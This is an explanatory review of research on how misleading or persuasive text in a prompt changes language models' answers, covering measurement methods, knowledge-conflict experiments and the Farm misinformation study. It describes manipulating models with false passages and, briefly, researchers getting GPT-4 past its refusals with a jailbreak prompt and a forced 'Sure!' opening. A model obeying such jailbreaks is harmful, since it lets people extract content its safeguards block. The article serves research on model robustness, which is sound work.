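# How Persuasive and Counterfactual Text in Context Changes Language Models' Answers

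## What does it mean to say that a text changed a model's belief?

Large language models often answer a question differently when the prompt also includes a text that bears on it. A model asked for the capital of Australia will normally answer Canberra, but some models will answer Melbourne if the question follows an official-looking notice that the government has moved there. Researchers have studied this effect with invented passages, with users who insist that a right answer is wrong, and with political books tens of thousands of words long. They commonly describe the result as a change in the model's beliefs, but that phrase covers several different events, and an experiment that records one of them can easily miss another.

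### Context, training and stated belief

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of computation, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), "Louisiana" gets a high probability and "banana" a low one. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. This choice usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

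The result depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The context is all the text the model processes when it answers, including instructions, documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from training alone, with no supporting text in the context ("parameter" is another word for weight). The Melbourne notice creates a knowledge conflict, in which a passage in the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

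A model's stated belief is the answer it gives to a question, or the probability it assigns to each possible answer. A belief check is a question an experimenter asks to record the stated belief before, during or after the model reads a text.

### Why researchers use the word "belief"

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and most experimenters proceed without settling the question. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, urges caution with the word "belief", which was originally used of people who find something out by engaging with the world and then act and speak differently. Shanahan thinks less caution is needed as developers enable models to process images, fetch web pages and run code. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that a system "quasi-believes" something if an observer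 can interpret its behaviour as believing it, which leaves open whether the system really believes it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, take a similar approach, which they call functionalist and deflationary. They look at whether a model endorses a proposition (meaning only that its output presents the proposition as true), gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it.

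The case for saying "belief" rather than "output" is that a model's answer to one question often predicts what it will do when asked in another way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 16 different requests about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some requests were for a probability, others for a decision about testing the patient or a bet at given odds. They then used a statistical model to explain all 16 responses with one hidden number per case, which represented the degree of belief. For highly capable language models, its predictions of held-back responses put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker language models were much less predictable.

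In the best models, the answer to a plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of responses, which gives some support for relying on stated beliefs. However, stated probabilities can omit information that affects a model's decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. The decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that was missing from the stated probabilities, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

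Neither result would convince everyone that a model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein consider behaviour weak evidence of belief and would look inside the model for a representation of truth that it uses to produce its output. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The functional sense of belief is enough for measuring how a text affects a model's answers.

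### Writing the change down

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, a study of how debating and reading move models' opinions, write a shift in stated belief as

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

Here x is the question, y is an answer to it, and c is the text that has accumulated before the question, such as an article or a debate. The symbol ∅ means that no text came before the question, though the model still receives the question itself. The vertical bar means "given", so p(y | x, c) is the probability of answer y given question x and text c. The arrow marks the change from the probability without c to the probability with it. For behaviour, Geng and colleagues replace y with an action a, which the model chooses from a set of available actions.

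Suppose a model is asked whether it supports or opposes a ban on single-use plastics, and it answers "support" with probability 0.90. After an article against the ban, that probability falls to 0.60. The stated belief has moved by 30 percentage points, but "support" is still the more likely answer, so an experimenter who always records the most likely answer will see no change. If the experimenter instead samples one answer before the article and one after, the answer will switch from "support" to "oppose" in 36% of trials (0.90 × 0.40), and the experimenter might wrongly report that the model's belief reversed.

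The formula describes a change in answers in the same way whether the model has weighed an argument or is only going along with the text.

### Change that lasts and change that does not

Reading a text doesn't change a model's weights. The model computes its next answer from the same weights and a longer input that includes the text. In a fresh session, meaning a new conversation that contains none of the earlier text, the input is x alone again and the model returns to its original distribution of answers. Herrmann and Levinstein count this among the advantages of studying language models, since each new conversation starts from the same state with no memory of earlier prompts. Researchers can therefore test a model on many persuasive texts in separate conversations without the earlier texts affecting its answers, as they might affect a person's.

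Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from the instance, which is the weights together with a particular text in the context. They had two models reason about a case in five separate attempts, then asked for a probability several times after each attempt. About half of the variation in the probabilities was associated with which attempt's reasoning was in the context. Two instances of one model can therefore express different beliefs at the same time, even without any outside text.

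A text can affect later conversations through stored memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the software keeps short statements about the user and inserts them as ordinary text before the first message of each later conversation. In the notation above, a memory is another c. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, ChatGPT in 2024 saved mainly what users asked it to remember, and a year later it began to draw on past chats through a background process. A conversation that looks new to the user may therefore contain a summary of an argument from an earlier one.

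Further training is the other route. It alters the weights, so it can change p(y | x, ∅) itself. According to an OpenAI help page, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. Whether any single text has an effect after such training is a separate question from whether it changed an answer in the original conversation. Geng and colleagues measured shifts immediately after exposure and left open how long they last.

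### Four ways to measure a shift

The simplest method is to ask a multiple-choice question twice, without the new text and then with it, and count flips, the cases in which the chosen option changes. This count is easy to understand but coarse. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) formalizes the problem: a flip occurs only when the shift caused by the new text is at least as large as the original answer's initial lead. A low flip rate can therefore mean either that the model resists pressure or that its original answers had large leads. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang (2026) found in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when a model's own repeated answers were far from unanimous than when all 21 agreed.

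The form of the question also matters. When Huang and Zhang asked yes-or-no questions, pressure often pushed models toward the word "no", even though "no" gives opposite verdicts in answer to "was the action wrong?" and "was it acceptable?". When a question has only one correct option, a model will look inconsistent simply because it is bad at the task. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by using questions for which any option is correct.

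Agreement ratings can capture smaller changes. Geng and colleagues asked models for a rating from 0 (full agreement with the opposing statement) to 100 (full agreement with the supporting statement) and counted movement away from the starting side as positive. A model that moves from 30 to 45 scores +15, as does one that moves from 80 to 65. An initial rating of exactly 50 has no starting side, so this rule can't assign a direction to the change. One large reversal and many small adjustments can also produce the same average. The model writes the rating itself, so a 70 from one model may not express the same degree of agreement as a 70 from another.

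Instead of asking the model to write a number, the experimenter can read off the probability it assigns to "A", "B" or "C" as the first token of its reply. These first-token probabilities can reveal shifts far too small to change the answer, but the first token may have little to do with the answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the probabilities often disagreed with what chat-trained models went on to write, partly because replies opened with "Sure" or with a refusal. The mismatch remained even when the prompt forced the reply to start with an option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article, not the chosen option. The measure is even less suitable for newer models that write out their reasoning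 first, because their answer comes long after the first token.

A model's actions can help test whether a shift extends beyond what it says. Geng and colleagues gave models simulated tools and had a second model judge which stance each choice implied. In one of their examples, a model that has come to favour veganism in its answers might also book a vegan restaurant. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* that models chose worse settings for software tools when stored memories described the user as impatient or thrifty, in tasks where the trait was irrelevant.

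A model's belief can shift without changing its actions, because actions tend to change only when the belief crosses a threshold. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking at any probability of winning above one third, so a model whose belief that it will win falls from 60% to 40% should still take the bet. Task demands and safety training also affect a model's actions, and the judge may misread those actions.

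### Counting flips

The flip rate is the share of a model's initial answers, usually correct ones, that it gives up after reading a text. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) expresses it as the probability that the second answer is wrong given that the first was correct. It also defines a recovery rate for changes from wrong to correct.

In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After it reads a misleading passage on each topic, 12 of those 80 answers become wrong. The flip rate is 12/80, or 15%. The denominator is 80 because the other 20 answers were already wrong. If 5 of those 20 become correct, the overall score drops only from 80 to 73, and a report of the score alone would hide that 17 answers changed.

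Now suppose the experimenter asks the questions again with no passage, and 3 of the 80 correct answers flip anyway. The experimenter can then credit only 9 of the 12 flips to the passage, an effect of 11.25 percentage points. The subtraction doesn't show which 9 flips the passage caused.

A model may change its answer when asked again because it samples its answers. If it gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two independent draws will differ in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Real models usually change less than that when asked again in the same conversation, because the earlier answer is still in the context and the model tends to repeat it. Even so, Huang and Zhang found that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on long arithmetic problems without any pressure. A study that reported only the raw rate of changed answers would have attributed all of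 those changes to persuasion.

### What a sound experiment compares

Huang and Zhang control for this strictly by replaying the same conversation with the user's objection deleted and everything else identical to the byte, then subtracting the result. The repeated question has to be neutral, since even a short query can act as pressure. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, cite an earlier experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. They also recommend sampling each answer many times, and took 20 samples per question. If a model changes its answer in one sample out of five, its most likely reply is still the original answer, and an experimenter who records only that reply will report no effect.

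Re-asking does not rule out that any long insertion would have disturbed the answers, so the experimenter also needs a neutral text of equal length. Dabas and colleagues used neutral memories as this control. Tool settings degraded at rates of 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories, compared with 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories.

A passage that argues for a claim also asserts it, and the assertion alone may cause most of the change in a model's answer. Gupta and colleagues found that models adopted a particular answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the user's objection named it than when the user merely objected. A third control therefore states the rival answer without arguing for it. If the assertion comes from the user, this control also measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to regardless of the merits of what they say.

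With all the controls in place, the invented example might continue like this:

| What comes before the second question | Flips among 80 correct answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3 | 3.75% |
| Neutral text of equal length | 4 | 5% |
| Bare assertion of a wrong answer | 8 | 10% |
| Passage that argues for the wrong answer | 12 | 15% |

On these figures, the passage produces 9 more flips than re-asking but only 4 more than a bare assertion, so at most 4 can be credited to its arguments. Some of those 4 may be due to the passage being longer than the assertion, so a careful experimenter would pad the assertion with neutral text. A gap of 4 in 80 could also easily be chance, so a real study would need many more questions.

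The comparisons hold only if nothing else differs between the conditions. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the reply's format from the user's objection to the original question and slightly reworded it. One small model then gave in to the objection 19 points more often, and another 8 points less often. A model's behavior can also change over time, so the control and the test need to be run close together. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that the rate at which a commercial model gave to a partner it knew nothing about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, under the same model name.

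These comparisons let researchers set an exposure baseline, which is how far a model's answers move when it only reads a text of a given length, quality and stance that someone else wrote. Experiments with a counter-attitudinal essay, one that argues for a position its writer does not hold, need this baseline because a model that has just written such an essay has it in context, where it can affect the next answer like any other text. Only movement beyond the baseline could come from having written the essay, or from self-attribution, which means telling a model, truly or falsely, that a given text is its own.

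## When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, which does it follow?

When researchers put a sentence or article that contradicts a model's training before a question and don't tell the model which to follow, recent models mostly answer from the text. They give the trained answer more often if the passage is absurd or contradicts itself, if something else in the context supports the trained answer, or if the prompt asks for the model's own knowledge. Early studies reported such different figures that later researchers treated them as contradictory, and much of the newer work tries to explain the differences.

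### Changing one name in a passage

The question first came up in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search program fetches documents and a language model, called the reader, answers from them. Developers want the reader to use the documents because facts change after training ends. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readers do this. For questions whose answer was a name, place, date or number, the researchers replaced every mention of that answer in the accompanying passage with another of the same kind. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany.

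The readers were versions of T5, a Google language model, which the researchers had trained further on one of two question sets: Natural Questions, a general set, or NewsQA, which is based on news articles. They counted only questions that a reader had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and they summarised the results with a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer after the swap, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. The reader trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the one trained on NewsQA did so in up to 75%.

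Later papers usually cite this study as evidence that models keep their trained answers when a passage contradicts them. That is fair for NewsQA but less so for Natural Questions. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) restates one of the Natural Questions results as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes. The ratio for this result is 27%, but it leaves out the remaining 36% of answers, which matched neither name. Measured as a flip rate, which counts every answer other than the original, the same result is 83%. Altered passages often led the model to give a third answer, partly because of the editing. When Longpre and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they could find the expected answer in 82% of altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. Even replacing "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", which creates no conflict, led to a third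 answer at least 15% of the time.

Larger readers relied more on what they had learned in training. On questions whose answers had appeared in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Training on passages that often lacked the answer had the same effect, because the reader learned to answer without using them. Longpre and colleagues reduced this reliance on memory by adding altered passages to the training set. The ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unfamiliar questions with normal passages rose by 4 to 7 points. How much a reader relies on its passage therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

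Chen and colleagues found the same thing with a T5-based reader that takes in up to 100 passages at once. When they swapped the answer in all of them, the ratio was only 3.6%. The number of passages at test time made little difference, since a reader trained on 100 passages per question and tested on just one had a ratio of 1.5%. A reader both trained and tested on one passage had a ratio of 14.1%. The gap came from training. A set of 100 passages contained the right answer for 89% of questions and a single passage for only 48.5%, so the reader trained on 100 had learned to take its answers from the text.

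The model relied more on what it learned in training when the passages disagreed with one another. When the answer was swapped in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%.

### A fluent passage for the rival answer

A swapped name leaves behind clues to the old one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and goes on to mention the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. To remove such clues, the researchers had a model write the contradicting passage from scratch. One of their items asks for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and it went through these steps:

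1. The model under test answers with no documents. It names Demis Hassabis and writes a paragraph about how Hassabis founded and led the company. If a model replies that it doesn't know, the researchers drop the question, but they keep wrong answers, because those come from training too.
2. The researchers change the answer to Jeff Dean, and ChatGPT makes up a passage that supports it.
3. Another model, built to judge whether one text implies another, checks that each passage really supports its answer.
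4. The model under test reads its own paragraph about Hassabis and answers again. If it no longer names Hassabis, the researchers discard the item, on the grounds that the model never held the answer firmly. They discarded 4.7% of ChatGPT's items on one question set this way, and 16.6% for a smaller model, Vicuna-33B.
5. The model then reads the Dean passage, either alone or together with the Hassabis passage, and chooses between Hassabis, Dean and "uncertain".

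The table lists the ratios from Xie and colleagues alongside those that Chen and colleagues report or restate. The ratios for ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works.

| What the model read | Model | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, name swapped | T5 reader from the 2021 study | 27% |
| One passage, name swapped | Reader trained on one passage per question | 14.1% |
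| One passage, name swapped | Reader trained on 100 passages per question | 1.5% |
| 100 passages, name swapped in all | Reader trained on 100 passages per question | 3.6% |
| Two fluent passages for the rival answer | ChatGPT | 3.7% |
| Two fluent passages for the rival answer | GPT-4 | 8.9% |
| One fluent passage for each answer | ChatGPT | 43.0% |
| One fluent passage for each answer | GPT-4 | 65.4% |

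The models differ from row to row, so the table alone can't show that fluency matters. Xie and colleagues tested both crude and fluent passages on the same models. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly kept their trained answers when the passage had a name swapped in, and mostly gave them up when it was fluent. The quality of the passage therefore had a large effect even when the model was the same.

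Xie and colleagues describe the last two rows as confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that fits existing beliefs. This fits GPT-4, which still chose the two answers equally often when two passages supported the rival answer and only one supported its own. It fits ChatGPT less well, because ChatGPT chose the rival answer more often than its own when the evidence was balanced. For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than their content. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 83% when it came second.

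The comparison also favours the trained answer. The model wrote the supporting paragraph itself, and step 4 removes every item in which that paragraph failed to produce the trained answer. No equivalent filter was applied to the rival passage. Some of the model's apparent preference for the trained answer may therefore come from familiar wording or from the selection.

### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

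These experiments all use altered or invented text, mostly to push a model away from a correct answer. In ordinary use, the model is often mistaken or outdated and the document is correct. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, collected questions that models got wrong without a passage, then gave them a genuine passage containing the answer. For example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the passage described his nine months in bed with cholera.

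Across six question sets, the three open models kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On NewsQA, where the 2021 study had found up to 75%, the figure was below 1% for the two models in the paper's main comparison. But on average, the models switched to the correct answer only about 77% of the time, and to a different wrong answer about 21% of the time. They failed to update more often when the old answer appeared somewhere in the passage, as it would if the Tesla text had mentioned malaria.

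The result is good evidence that crude editing exaggerated how often models keep their trained answers in practice. It is weaker evidence about well-learned facts, because Kortukov and colleagues chose questions that the models had got wrong, and a wrong guess is probably easier to override than the capital of France. They also picked the prompt that gave the most correct answers from the documents, which favours answers that follow the text.

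### What the prompt asks for

Most of this work assumes that a model ought to answer from the passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) dropped that assumption and varied the task. They first looked for claims that a model endorsed under several rewordings while rejecting the alternative. For each claim, they prepared one passage that agreed with it and two that contradicted it, one plausible and one implausible. For example, if a model endorses the claim that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact cut the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity. The implausible passage attributes them to a dance party that a witch held for tiny aliens.

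The models then had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from their own knowledge alone, report both views, or answer from two passages that disagreed. Contradictions hardly affected copying but lowered scores on every task that required knowledge, whichever source the prompt specified. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could not fully set aside either source when told to. Asked to use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Asked to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on agreeing ones.

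The large fall to 33.7% doesn't imply a similar drop on settled facts, because the questions came from collections in which each question has at least two acceptable answers. The plausible passage supported a position found in real sources, and the model's training data may have included that position.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons makes a passage more persuasive. They added an explanation of why the model's own view was mistaken to some of the plausible passages, and repeated other passages to the same length as a control. When the task was to answer from the passage, repetition helped about as much as explanation, and sometimes more. When the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge, explanations pulled models away from their trained answers much more than repetition did. An argument may therefore have an effect that repeating the claim lacks, but only when the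 model isn't told to follow the text.

### Can anyone predict which source will win?

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) proposes that earlier researchers disagreed because they were studying three different situations, or regimes. If the model sees only a single passage, whether it follows the passage or its training should depend on how coherent the passage is. If the model's own answer is also in the context, the outcome should depend on how firmly training fixed the fact, which Jeripity Venkata estimates from monthly Wikipedia page views. If the prompt specifies which source to use, the outcome should depend on that instruction.

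The experiments tested five models on 450 PopQA questions. Each contradicting passage was a single sentence that named a wrong answer of the right type, such as another film director. It appeared either directly before the question or after the model had given its own answer in an earlier turn. In a further test on 100 questions, the prompt asked the model to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

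| Model | Followed the sentence, shown alone | Followed it after giving its own answer | The same, for obscure and for famous subjects | Followed it when asked for its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 95% and 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 95% and 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 96% and 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 85% and 54% | 51% |
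| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 64% and 43% | 71% |

(The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous subjects, but the results list that figure for obscure ones.)

The effect of fame is the best evidence for the framework. Four of the five models resisted contradictory passages clearly more often when the subject was well known, and the result held up under several ways of counting evasive replies. Xie and colleagues had already found this pattern in GPT-4, which kept its own answer about 80% of the time on the most popular questions when it was given a passage supporting each side. Jeripity Venkata also checked whether answers were easier to overturn when the subject's Wikidata entry was edited often, a possible sign of unstable facts. Edit frequency made no difference after accounting for page views.

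The effect of answering first is harder to interpret. When the prompt included GPT-5.5's answer after the words "you said", the model still followed the contradicting sentence 98% of the time. The rate fell to 84% only when the answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn. But that version also opened the second turn with "New source disagrees", which the others did not, so either the earlier turn or the warning could have caused the drop.

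The framework is much less convincing as an explanation of the older results. It starts from a contrast between Longpre and colleagues' reader models, which often kept their trained answers, and Xie and colleagues' chatbots, which followed the passage, and it gives 47% as the rate at which the readers kept to their training. But in Chen and colleagues' restatement, 47% is the share of answers that followed the passage, and only 17% kept the original. The framework attributes the contrast to coherence, an explanation that Xie and colleagues already proposed and tested in 2023. Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence and acknowledges this. The new data also cast doubt on the explanation, because a bare sentence with no supporting detail overrode the trained answer 98 or 99% of the time in the leading commercial models. Perhaps a passage doesn't need to be fluent or convincing as long as it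 contains nothing that points back to the old answer.

The framework is wrong about two more of the contradictions it sets out to resolve. One is supposedly between Xie and colleagues and a separate paper, but the bibliography entry for that paper points to Xie and colleagues' own, so the disagreement is between two conditions of one experiment. The other concerns Chen and colleagues' low ratios, which the framework attributes to the number of passages. Results from their reader that was trained on 100 passages and given only one at test time rule that out.

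The framework also predicts that a subject's fame should matter little when the passage is the only text in the context that bears on the answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) test this directly in *Memory vs. Context?*, although they did not design the experiment for that purpose. They gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Nothing in the context supports Warsaw, yet 17 of the 31 models kept the trained answer more often for countries that people write about more. The prediction therefore isn't a general rule, though it may still hold for recent commercial assistants, since many of the tested models are small or several years old.

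The three regimes work better as a checklist for comparing experiments, covering what the passage was like, whether the model's own answer was in the context, and what the prompt asked for. The framework mostly relabels the early findings, and its new contribution is measuring how fame and instructions affect current models' answers.

### Small changes with large effects

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues, which had used one prompt and one set of facts, the world's capitals. They added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book and which sport an athlete plays. Larger models again tended to keep the trained answer more often. The researchers also asked the questions with no conflicting statement, and found that some small models followed the context because they hadn't learned the answer in training. Most of the small models couldn't name a single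 author correctly. An experiment without this check will wrongly count such models as giving up a trained answer.

The effects of other factors had no consistent direction. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, lowered the share of trained answers by about 13 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It raised the share by 21 points in the "Instruct" versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 family and lowered it by 5 in the "Reasoning" versions. The wording of the question could outweigh all the other factors. Replacing the question-and-answer format with a sentence for the model to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed the share of trained answers by up to 95 points in one model (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80).

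Compared with a one-sentence claim, a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the passage's answer in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. But in Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, placing a paragraph of similar length about plant cells between the false claim and the question also raised the share of answers that followed the claim, from 29% to 93%. Without this neutral text, researchers testing that model would have credited coherence with an effect that irrelevant prose can also produce. In the other model families, the plant-cell paragraph often lowered the share, by as much as 39 points, so the neutral control has to be run on the same model as the test.

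### The competition inside the model

Language models pass information between positions in a text through components called attention heads. Each head gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others and copies information from them. According to Sun and colleagues, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that some heads mainly promote the answer the model learned in training, while others mainly promote the answer in the context. Jin and colleagues could reduce the conflict by disabling or altering particular heads.

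Those roles don't appear to be fixed. As Fouilhé and colleagues recount, Li and colleagues (2025) found that "memory heads" and "context heads" can switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The labels therefore describe what a head did on a certain kind of prompt. Altering one head may not reliably change how much a model relies on its documents, and the effects of altering several don't simply add up.

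Fouilhé and colleagues also looked at where in the model the choice becomes visible. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the remembered answer and the one in the context separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This shows where a preference can first be read off, but not what produced it or whether the model represents the winning answer as true.

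When a model is given many passages, its answer also depends on which ones it relies on. Chen and colleagues ranked passages by how much attention the model gave them. Swapping the answer in the top quarter changed about 30% of the model's answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter, so the model was relying on a handful of passages and largely ignoring the rest.

### Following a passage without believing it

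Longpre and colleagues count it as a failure when a model sticks to its trained answer, while Xie and colleagues worry that a model that abandons that answer is easy to deceive. Both views are reasonable, because the right response depends on what the user wants and how reliable the text is. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final will have learned that Argentina are the champions, and should accept a note in the prompt that Spain beat them. A user who asks about an alternative-history novel wants the novel's facts. Developers train models to work from supplied text, so a model's following a passage is weak evidence that its belief has changed.

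Several of these results suggest that models often answer from the text when the experimenter wanted the true answer. The clearest evidence is in the last column of the regimes table. GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence 98% of the time, but followed the same sentence only 6% of the time when the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge. The trained answer was still available, and the model could distinguish it from the one in the text. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage along with questions it had previously answered from memory. It repeated its earlier answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. An irrelevant passage gives no reason to doubt the earlier answer, so ChatGPT was probably treating the task as answering from the supplied text.

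A model can also appear to agree with a passage when it is only copying from it. Chen and colleagues changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won" to "the 1995 Bills did not win". When every sentence containing the answer had been negated, their reader, a small model from 2022, still gave the original answer (here, 1995 as the year of the victory) about 71% of the time. It was picking out a date of the right kind with little regard to what the sentence asserted.

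Compliance with the prompt doesn't fully explain why models follow false passages. DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence 71% of the time even when the prompt asked for its own knowledge, and GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its accuracy on disputed questions under a similar instruction. The models may have misapplied the instruction, or the passage may have affected what they treated as their own knowledge.

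Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, measured how often models point out that a passage contradicts what they learned in training. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on items from Xie and colleagues' collection, from another existing test and from a new set on health, economics and psychology. They used only questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a passage. They asked for a short justification and an answer, without telling the models which source to prefer. The models adopted the passage's answer in most cases on every set except the other existing test, whose false claims were often blatant. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict.

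Models that flagged the conflict usually kept the trained answer. Some, especially Gemini and Qwen, flagged it but followed the passage anyway, which Luo and colleagues call flagged adoption. In those cases the answer alone would suggest a changed belief, but the justification shows that the model still had its earlier information and detected the conflict. Gemini and the two open models also noted conflicts in their written reasoning that they left out of the justification, so a model may have detected a conflict even when its reply has no caveat.

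Luo and colleagues then embedded false documents in realistic requests. In one, a user asks for help updating an emergency department's protocol for stab wounds, using an article that recommends the wrong procedure. GPT-5.4 tended to complete the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. All five models flagged fewer conflicts as the documents became more plausible. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents and about a quarter of the most plausible. A model that doesn't flag a plausible falsehood may have accepted it, failed to compare it with what it learned in training, or detected the conflict and continued with the task.

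## Can a model be talked out of a fact it knows?

In most experiments with conflicting passages, the model reads a false claim and answers once. In a conversation, a user can repeat the claim, reply to the model's objections and try another approach. When researchers simulated such users, every model they tested abandoned some of its correct answers, with the share ranging from a few per cent to nearly all. Weak models mostly change their answers as soon as the user states the false claim, while stronger ones tend to change them only after the user argues for it.

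### The Farm experiment

In *The Earth is Flat because…*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that later studies followed. They began with 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer correctly without looking anything up, taking 500 each from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), Natural Questions, and TruthfulQA, which concentrates on common misconceptions. They used each Natural Questions item twice. In one version the user denies the right answer (claiming that Orlando Bloom's character in *The Lord of the Rings* is not Legolas), and in the other the user gives a wrong one (claiming that he is Aragorn). Five human checkers helped remove faulty items, which left 1,952 in the final dataset, named Farm for "Fact to Misinform".

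GPT-4 also wrote the misinformation, which consists of one plain false statement per item and nine longer passages supporting it. Three passages use logical appeals (evidence), three use credibility appeals (the speaker's credentials), and three use emotional appeals. GPT-4 refused to write most of the passages until the researchers used a jailbreak prompt and told it to begin its reply with "Sure!".

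One item asks which character in the Bible a whale swallowed. It goes through the experiment like this:

1. The model under test answers the question in multiple-choice form, with "don't know" among the options. The test continues only if it picks Jonah.
2. The user states that the character was Noah, and the model replies freely.
3. The researchers ask the multiple-choice question again. They leave this belief check out of the conversation history, so that the model has no record of it in later turns.
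4. If the model still picks Jonah, the user sends another message. In the logical version, the user claims that the only whale large enough to swallow a man had died out by Jonah's time. In the credibility version, the user professes to have spent a lifetime studying the Bible's original languages. The emotional version dwells on how astonished people must have been to hear that the survivor of the flood had also survived a whale. In a fourth version, the user only repeats the claim about Noah.
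5. The researchers check the model's belief after each message. They stop when it gives a wrong answer or when the user has sent four messages, and then run a final check.

Each conversation uses one approach throughout, so the user never switches from evidence to emotion. The main result is the misinformed rate after turn n:

MR@n = (questions answered correctly at the start but wrongly by turn n) / (questions answered correctly at the start)

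A model that changes its answer to "don't know" isn't counted as misinformed, so this measure is lower, possibly much lower, than a flip rate that includes every abandoned answer. ChatGPT abstained at some point in 17% to 44% of conversations, depending on the question set.

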